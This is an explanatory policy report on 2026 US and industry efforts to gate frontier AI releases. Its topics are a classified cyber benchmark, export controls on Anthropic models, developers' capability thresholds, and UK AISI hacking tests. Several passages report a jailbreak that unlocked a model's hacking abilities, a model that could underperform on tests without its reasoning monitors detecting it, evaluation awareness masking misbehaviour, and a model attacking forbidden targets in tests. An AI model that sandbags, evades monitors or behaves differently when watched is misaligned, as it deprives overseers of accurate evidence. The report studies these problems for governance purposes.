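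In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR compares the May draft of the order with the version Trump signed on 2 June. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows 30.

### How a model becomes "covered"

The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process in its third section:

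1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified way to benchmark the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. The government sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
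4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run until the model's release to trusted partners, not its public release. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had the model for another 30, the public would wait 60 days. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last.

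Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The order is also ambiguous about the director's role, because "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or applying it to a particular model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks it means applying the threshold, and expects the process to run as a classified intelligence function. On either reading, an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian regulator, makes the decision.

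Designation under the order brings no duties, unlike entry into the EU's strictest tier. Another section directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The benchmark therefore identifies models that defenders will want and attackers could misuse.

The order says that nothing in its third section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only that section and does not limit the government's powers under other laws. At the time, however, many people took it at face value. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration had little appetite to regulate the industry.

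### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The Brennan Center (2026) describes it as the publicly accessible version of the new model Mythos 5. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

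The document was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has often sent such letters about semiconductors bound for China. These letters usually concern particular customers, but this one covered every foreigner.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply the model to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed unavailable. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

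### The legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

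Both grounds required Commerce to take new legal positions, including that an AI model is an item that export law controls. A Biden-era rule would have controlled model weights, but the Trump administration had abandoned it in 2025. Export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, but the letter did not say what the models were necessary for.

Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export. But its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review adds that someone with access to a model has only potential access to answers it has not yet generated, and BIS has said that potential access does not count as release. Mayer Brown notes that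 a bill in Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. China's draft export list exempts remote access.

The legal ground based on military intelligence fits the facts better. A model that can find unknown flaws and write working attacks would interest foreign spies, and Mayer Brown accepts that this concern has a factual basis. But the regulation is tied to particular countries, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it to control all foreigners' access. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

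### The evidence of capability

The government has not published any test result to support the letter. Officials acted after an American company told them that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak reportedly gave users access to the model's full hacking ability, including finding software flaws unknown to the developers and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the problems were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

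Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it did not rest on a formal test or an agreed threshold. It reported that the warning had apparently come from Amazon. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, disputed part of this account before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. When members of Congress asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in another part of Commerce. He also said that no other agencies had conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

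Kessler did not say what the center had tested or what score would have been acceptable, so nobody outside the government can check whether a serious evaluation took place, though he may be right that one did. The benchmark in Trump's order is very unlikely to have been the basis for the evaluation, because the agencies had until 1 August to develop it.

Such a benchmark would also not necessarily measure the reported concern, which was a jailbreak. A test of hacking ability is meant to measure the most a model can do, while a jailbreak shows that the public can reach abilities the developer meant to block. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that an item ends up with someone who should not have it. The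 models' underlying skill is unlikely to have changed much in 18 days. It is more likely that the safeguards, or the government's opinion of them, had changed.

A consistent capability trigger would also have applied to equally capable models from other companies. Lawfare noted in June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Some observers therefore suspected retaliation, but the public evidence doesn't establish whether they were right.

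### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next launch made it less likely that the government was interested only in Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to release it to everyone but limited the launch at the government's request. OpenAI described this as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. According to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, the company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default".

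On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The restriction had lasted 12 days. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do before the launch, but neither side published a score or threshold that explained the request. The government asked OpenAI to limit a model that was not yet on sale, but ordered Anthropic to restrict models that customers were already using.

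### De facto licensing

Critics soon argued that the voluntary scheme was really a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, said in June that the order had set up involuntary preapproval despite its wording. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) drew the same conclusion from the case of GPT-5.6.

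Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case in his August article, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps add up to one. The government punished one company under export law, asked a second to hold back its model, and then gave the second company permission to release it. After that, no developer could safely treat a request as optional. His October analysis for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), again calls the result a de facto licensing system.

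The strongest support for this argument is Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the order. Because of that threat, the scheme is voluntary only in a narrow legal sense.

Conner's public evidence still comes mainly from two cases in a single month, before the government had finished its framework. The threat also depends on the new reading of export law. If a court held that remote access is not an export, BIS would have much less power over a company that declined to take part. Calling the arrangement "licensing" may also make it sound more orderly than it is, because an ordinary licensing system has published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, and the public can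 find none of these here.

Conner does not object to the government having some power to block releases. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he wants Congress to define the power and to require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Without such limits, he argues, a president could secretly approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other, or hold back one company's model while a competitor's went on sale.

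### What is known of the framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework on time but has kept it secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only participating companies would see the details. The order does not require the government to publish them.

Most of what the public knows comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records in August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official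 letter of 30 October, in which the government withheld all 30 records. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and also cited exemptions for confidential business information and presidential communications.

The government did have to list what it was withholding:

| Record | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July |
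| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May |
| 28 messages that tell AI developers which trusted partners may have a covered model before release | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September |

The list shows that developers send the government confidential customer lists, and officials tell them which customers may have early access. These messages began five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already approving customers while they wrote the rules. The only record the government cited on its legal authority is the draft order.

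The list does not include which companies take part, which models are covered, or what score a model has to reach. In an October analysis, Conner asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It is also unclear what happens to open-weight models. Protect Democracy describes the framework as a review of models whose code is not public, while Axios' sources said that officials had discussed open-source models with the industry but did not say what the officials decided.

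### The case for testing cyber ability directly

The best argument for the order's trigger is that it measures something close to the danger itself, regardless of the model's compute or its developer's size. It would cover the efficient Claude models that fall below the American states' 10²⁶ threshold if they scored high enough, but not a huge model that was poor at hacking.

One advantage of keeping the benchmark secret is that developers cannot train a model on the questions, as a provider can with its own test questions under China's standard. They also cannot easily teach the model to fail the questions. Government testers could include real flaws that would be dangerous to publish, and would have less reason than the developer to report a flattering result.

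The agencies can change the test and the threshold without waiting for Congress, which matters because models have become better at hacking so quickly. A threshold that covered only one model in April might cover every leading model by winter, and the agencies would then have to decide whether to review all of them or only the strongest.

Just Security also published an article defending the order as groundwork for mandatory review. It argues that such a review would need a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the order starts to build one. The article also expresses regret that the order did not make the review binding.

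### The case against the order's version

Secrecy makes it hard to cheat on the test, but also hard for developers to check the results. If a hypothetical benchmark had 50 tasks and the threshold were 30 correct, a model with a true success rate of 55 per cent, below the required 60 per cent, would still have more than a one-in-four chance of being designated on a single run. The real figures are classified. With a public benchmark, the developer could repeat the test and show that the result was a fluke. Under the order, the agencies share their assessments "as appropriate", so a developer may learn its result without learning how close the model came to the threshold or whether the test was any good. Not knowing the threshold also makes it hard for developers to plan.

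The agencies also have wide discretion. They choose the tasks, set the threshold and help decide who gets the model early, and the order gives developers no right to challenge these decisions in court. Another Just Security article criticizes the order for leaving key parts of the process undefined, and suggests asking how the order empowers the White House and the industry together. Large companies might accept this process if it gave them close contact with officials and kept the details from their competitors. The EU, by contrast, publishes its criteria for designation and lets a provider ask for a reassessment.

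The test also covers only one risk. It would miss a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was bad at breaking into computers. For example, it would not flag Evo 2, whatever that model could do with DNA. The agencies could write similar tests for biology or for loss of human control, but the order does not direct them to.

Finally, a government can test a model before release only if it has access to it. The order relies on developers to offer that access, and the export threat works best on American companies that run their models on their own servers and have a lot of business to lose. The threat has little force against a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. American officials could download such a model and run the classified benchmark on it, and might well find that it met the threshold. But attackers could have downloaded it by then too, so it would be too late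 for the 30 days of early access to help.

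## Capability thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks

The US government keeps its cyber benchmark classified, but the leading AI developers publish their own thresholds. Since 2023 they have written safety frameworks that name the dangerous abilities a model might gain, set a level for each, and list the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches that level. Each level is a behaviour-based trigger that the company defines, tests for and can later rewrite. California and the European Union have now built these frameworks into their rules, so each company partly sets the thresholds that apply to it.

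### What the thresholds look like

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical for cybersecurity:

- without human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them
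- given only a goal, the model can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish

Neither condition contains a number. OpenAI has to decide how many systems are "many" and how good a target's protection must be.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), describes two ways to meet it, one of them numerical. Anthropic could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. For the second route, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

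Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, one of the levels for AI research applies when the use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The framework specifies no multiple, so Google would have to decide whether 1.5 times the historical rate was substantially faster.

All these thresholds describe real-world effects, which no test measures directly. The companies therefore use proxy tests and judge what the results imply about those effects.

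### How the law uses the frameworks

SB 53 lets each large developer choose the capability thresholds that determine which of its models need stronger safeguards. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework or for making materially false statements about following it, but not for setting a threshold too high. The developer may also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

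In the EU, providers of models in the AI Act's strictest category can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code must write a Safety and Security Framework that sets tiers of risk for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them, but the Code doesn't specify where the tiers should lie. The company compares its model with the tiers, leaves a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

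The Code does regulate who makes these judgements. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, explains that a company must assign responsibility for overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. If it gives ownership and assurance to different people, the manager who wants to release a model will not be the only person deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold.

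OpenAI's scale does not meet the requirement for a tier that the model has not reached, because the company's strongest models are already at Critical, the top level. Unless OpenAI adds a higher level, the scale cannot distinguish these models from a later one that is much better at hacking.

### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

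On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed the release, added safeguards, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

The evidence came from benchmarks and human experts. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39 per cent on that version, according to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, but during the test it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tried the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws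 in both and turned them into working attacks.

One browser and one operating system are weak evidence for a claim about "many" critical systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, also reports limits. On challenges involving real software and hardware, Astra's success rate at the Hard level was 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge at the top level, Elite. Another company could have honestly rated the model High from the same results and definition.

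OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, although the rating meant using more compute. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company's new monitoring took about 20 per cent extra compute, and that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as Astra approached the threshold. The definition of Critical was the same on 1 September as on 7 August, so there is no sign that OpenAI moved it to suit Astra. But a company that can rewrite a burdensome threshold just as its model gets close has an obvious conflict of interest.

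### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had also rated Critical. It used a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model has to break into by itself. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed it. AISI had planted a weak path in its earlier ranges for models to find, but left none in this one.

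| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve independent runs imply a true success rate of at least 78 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

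That figure applies only to the test conditions, in which AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI's runs cannot show how often it would have succeeded without that help. But if all three models had the same advantage, the error doesn't explain why both Astra models got in every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

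AISI concluded that the results supported the Critical rating for both models. The results mainly concern OpenAI's second condition, an attack from start to finish on a well-protected target, and are better evidence on that condition than anything OpenAI published in September. But the test used only one network, and a real company would have had a chance to notice an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run.

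### Anthropic's finding about its own research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns the pace of progress across many models, which is harder to observe than the capabilities of the single model OpenAI had to judge.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR, an evaluation group, had access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed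 the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR also carried out a larger study, for which its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks until late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

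METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without the other causes would have been 1.72. Under the policy, AI need only account for a substantial part of a doubling, so 1.9 is the figure to compare with 2. If AI alone had to double the pace, Anthropic would have been further from the threshold on the same evidence.

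The confidence interval includes 2, so even eleven weeks of unusually good access could not settle whether the threshold had been met. In the October prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it warned investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, and on 10 November it told them it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

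A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the later finding, which was about where the company's research was heading rather than about one model.

Letting expectations count toward a threshold makes sense because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research that produced the progress is finished. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had recognized one earlier acceleration only after the fact. If it had waited for proof of a doubling, the safeguards would also have come late.

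But outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a benchmark trend. Anthropic has not told the public which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed its forecasts from the published version, along with most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. The public knows about the redactions because METR had kept the right to reveal that they took place.

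The company also partly decides what happens when the threshold is met. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and strengthen its security research. Its policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic will not commit to following them unilaterally. California could probably enforce the plans but would have a weak case for enforcing the recommendations.

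### Results that come out too low

A high score is hard to get by accident, whereas a low one can have many causes other than a weak model.

Weak elicitation is the most common reason a test understates what a model can do. In the British test, the fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored 0 out of 12, and the institute might have reported that its network was safe from the model. With a limit of 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in at most five of its 11 completed runs. Evaluators normally set limits like these because computing and staff time cost money.

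The version a tester receives can also be weaker than the one customers get. AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an earlier range called The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version broke in on three of ten attempts and the newer one on six. With so few attempts, a gap that large in the newer version's favour would appear nearly one time in five even if the two were equally good. But the newer version also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a second range, which simulated an industrial control system and which no earlier model had beaten. A regulator that relied on the first version's results would have underestimated the newer one.

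Results can arrive too late to influence a release. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, before OpenAI launched it, but published the results on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. By then, GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for almost three months. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in November. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. It also notes that developers have considerable influence over when outside assessments happen and what they cover.

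The hardest problem is a model that can tell it is being tested and does worse on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers instructed the model to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing, even though those monitors read its reasoning. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this without instructions. The finding still makes any low score from such a model less reliable, because the usual check on whether it was trying may not work.

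Evaluation awareness can also make a model look better behaved than it is. OpenAI tested models with tempting targets they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may respect limits much better, as OpenAI believes, or it may be better at recognising when it is being tested. The rates alone cannot show which explanation is right. The same doubt applies to Fable 5.2's good result in Anthropic's audits.

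### Hard tests fill up

In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent. Researchers call such a test saturated because scores have almost no room left to rise.

Tests of dangerous abilities are becoming outdated just as quickly. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a model first completed The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, in April. AISI then built harder ranges, and two models beat the hardest the first time AISI used it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Anthropic has the same problem with its tests of AI research ability. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company lowered its confidence in its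 August assessment partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, but not how far past it the model is, and it cannot rule out greater abilities that the test was too easy to reveal. Testers can replace the questions, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. A law that named one benchmark and one pass mark would need an amendment every time this happened.

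A threshold that describes a real-world effect avoids that problem. A doubling in the pace of AI research will mean the same thing in 2030 as it does today, whatever tests exist by then. But it is hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Employees' estimates are not much better. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI is very unlikely to help Anthropic as much as having its whole technical staff work four times as fast. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report in May, found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

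Anthropic had figures of eight, four and a little under two for how much AI was speeding up its work, and each measured something different. Its policy notes that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. A company could choose a measure that kept it below the threshold, or one that made it appear above it.

### Allowing for what the tests miss

Outside testing is the obvious response to most of these problems. AISI, Irregular and METR each found something that OpenAI or Anthropic had not told the public, and they didn't always support the company's account. But they depend on the company for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from limited checks up to an audit that could rule out serious deception by the company. It places the best current practice at the first level and considers the top two not yet feasible. OpenAI's *Democratic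 governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release.

Repeated tests and safety margins work together, because the margin has to cover whatever progress happens between one test and the next. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimates of how fast models' cyber time horizon grows. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it doubled every eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months. The size of the margin follows from the doubling time:

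margin = 2^(months between tests ÷ doubling time in months)

Suppose a developer tests its models every six months and wants extra safeguards in place before they can do ten-hour hacking tasks. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of task that models can do grows by a factor of 2.4 between tests, so the safeguards should start when models can do tasks of about four hours. With tests every three months, they could wait until about six and a half hours. If the developer had tested every six months but relied on the older estimate of the doubling time, it would have set its trigger at about six hours. Models just below that trigger would have reached ten hours in about three and a half months, well before the next test. AISI capped the number of tokens each model could use, so the true time horizons may have been longer.

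OpenAI's announcement of 7 August shows another approach: treating a danger as present when tests cannot rule it out. The company tightened its controls 25 days before it was satisfied that Astra was Critical. The approach suits capability tests well because they mostly err by underestimating what a model can do. Under this approach, a developer does not presume that a model is safe because it performed poorly, whatever the reason.

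Treating a model as dangerous unless tests rule that out produces more false alarms, especially as tests saturate. Once models reach the top score on the hardest available test, developers can no longer use it to rule out dangerous capabilities, so every new frontier model counts as dangerous by default. The capability threshold then applies to every developer near the frontier, whatever their models can do, and someone still has to decide which developers are near it.

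OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. The duty would begin before there was a finished model to test, so a capability score could not determine which runs it covered. The simplest alternative would be to set the threshold by the amount of compute used in training.

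## US federal proposals that combine company size, compute and capability

Training keeps getting cheaper, so a compute threshold that covers a few rich companies today will cover many ordinary ones in a few years. Three proposals for a federal law, all from the first ten days of June 2026, address this problem. Two add conditions on a company's finances, and the third leaves the threshold to be set later.

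The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a U.S. House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 2 June. OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the same day, and Anthropic released its policy framework eight days later. In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). None of these proposals has become law.

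### What the scope clauses require

| Proposal | Conditions for coverage | Where testing comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | A model above 10²⁶ operations **and** gross revenue above $50 million in the previous year | After coverage: licensed outside organisations judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | A model above 10²⁶ operations **and** revenue above $50 million **and** at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years | After coverage: the developer sets its own risk thresholds and checks its models against them |
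| OpenAI's blueprint | "The most capable frontier models", with no figure | A government test before release, and outside assessments for developers above capability thresholds that nobody has set yet |
| Anthropic's framework | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP **and** either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue **or** more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | After coverage: the developer and an outside evaluator test for four risks. A capability threshold may follow later |

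The choice between "and" and "or" matters most for a company that has raised a lot of money and sold nothing. Suppose a start-up spends $1.5 billion a year on research, has no revenue, and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Under the June draft, it isn't a frontier developer. Under the FRONTIER Act it is one, but only in the bottom tier, because it lacks the required $50 million in revenue. Anthropic's clause would cover it in full on research spending alone, which would close the gap that the revenue floor leaves in California's law.

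The House texts count gross revenue, so a supermarket chain that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would meet the June draft's $500 million floor for large developers even if it sold no AI products. Anthropic's proposal counts only revenue from AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft otherwise follows the state laws' definitions closely but allows penalties of up to $1 million a day.

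The FRONTIER Act dropped the revenue floor for the bottom tier and added a "very large" tier at the top, for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Only this tier has to undergo review by a licensed assessor. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. The bill recalculates a company's tier on the first day of every month, so a company could not spend most of a year above the line before the heavier duties began, as it can in California. (The bill prints its compute line as 10 × 26, which would be 260 operations. It must mean 10²⁶.)

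A more serious problem is that the bill's thresholds could only be raised. An official in the Commerce Department would have to review them at least every two years and set them at the level that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, taking more efficient algorithms into account. If developers learned to build dangerous models with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that would justify a lower compute threshold, but the official could not set one. Anthropic's proposal would have an agency review its criteria every year and would not limit the agency to raising them.

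The June draft has a second scope clause, which would block state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The federal duties apply only above 10²⁶ operations and $50 million, but the block applies to any model. Nobody yet knows how courts would read the quoted phrase, but a state might be unable to regulate how a small firm trained a model at 3 × 10²⁴ operations, even though no federal rule applied to the firm either. Bullock thinks the draft is the best federal framework so far, but that Congress should narrow this clause before passing it.

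### Testing in the two companies' plans

OpenAI's blueprint gives testing the largest role. Once the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. The center could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be weakest when the center was busiest.

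Khan also observes that the blueprint's promise to spare start-ups depends entirely on a threshold that OpenAI has not defined. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so a federal act based on the blueprint might well use their figures of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. The capability thresholds for outside assessments would need tests that do not exist yet, especially for AI that speeds up AI research. The center would develop those tests with the developers. Khan writes that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which means AI that builds better AI.

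The scope section of Anthropic's proposal describes covered models as those capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but its criteria for covering a developer are based on compute and money and include no test of capability. Covered developers would then have to test their models for hacking, loss of control, help with biological weapons, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense over time.

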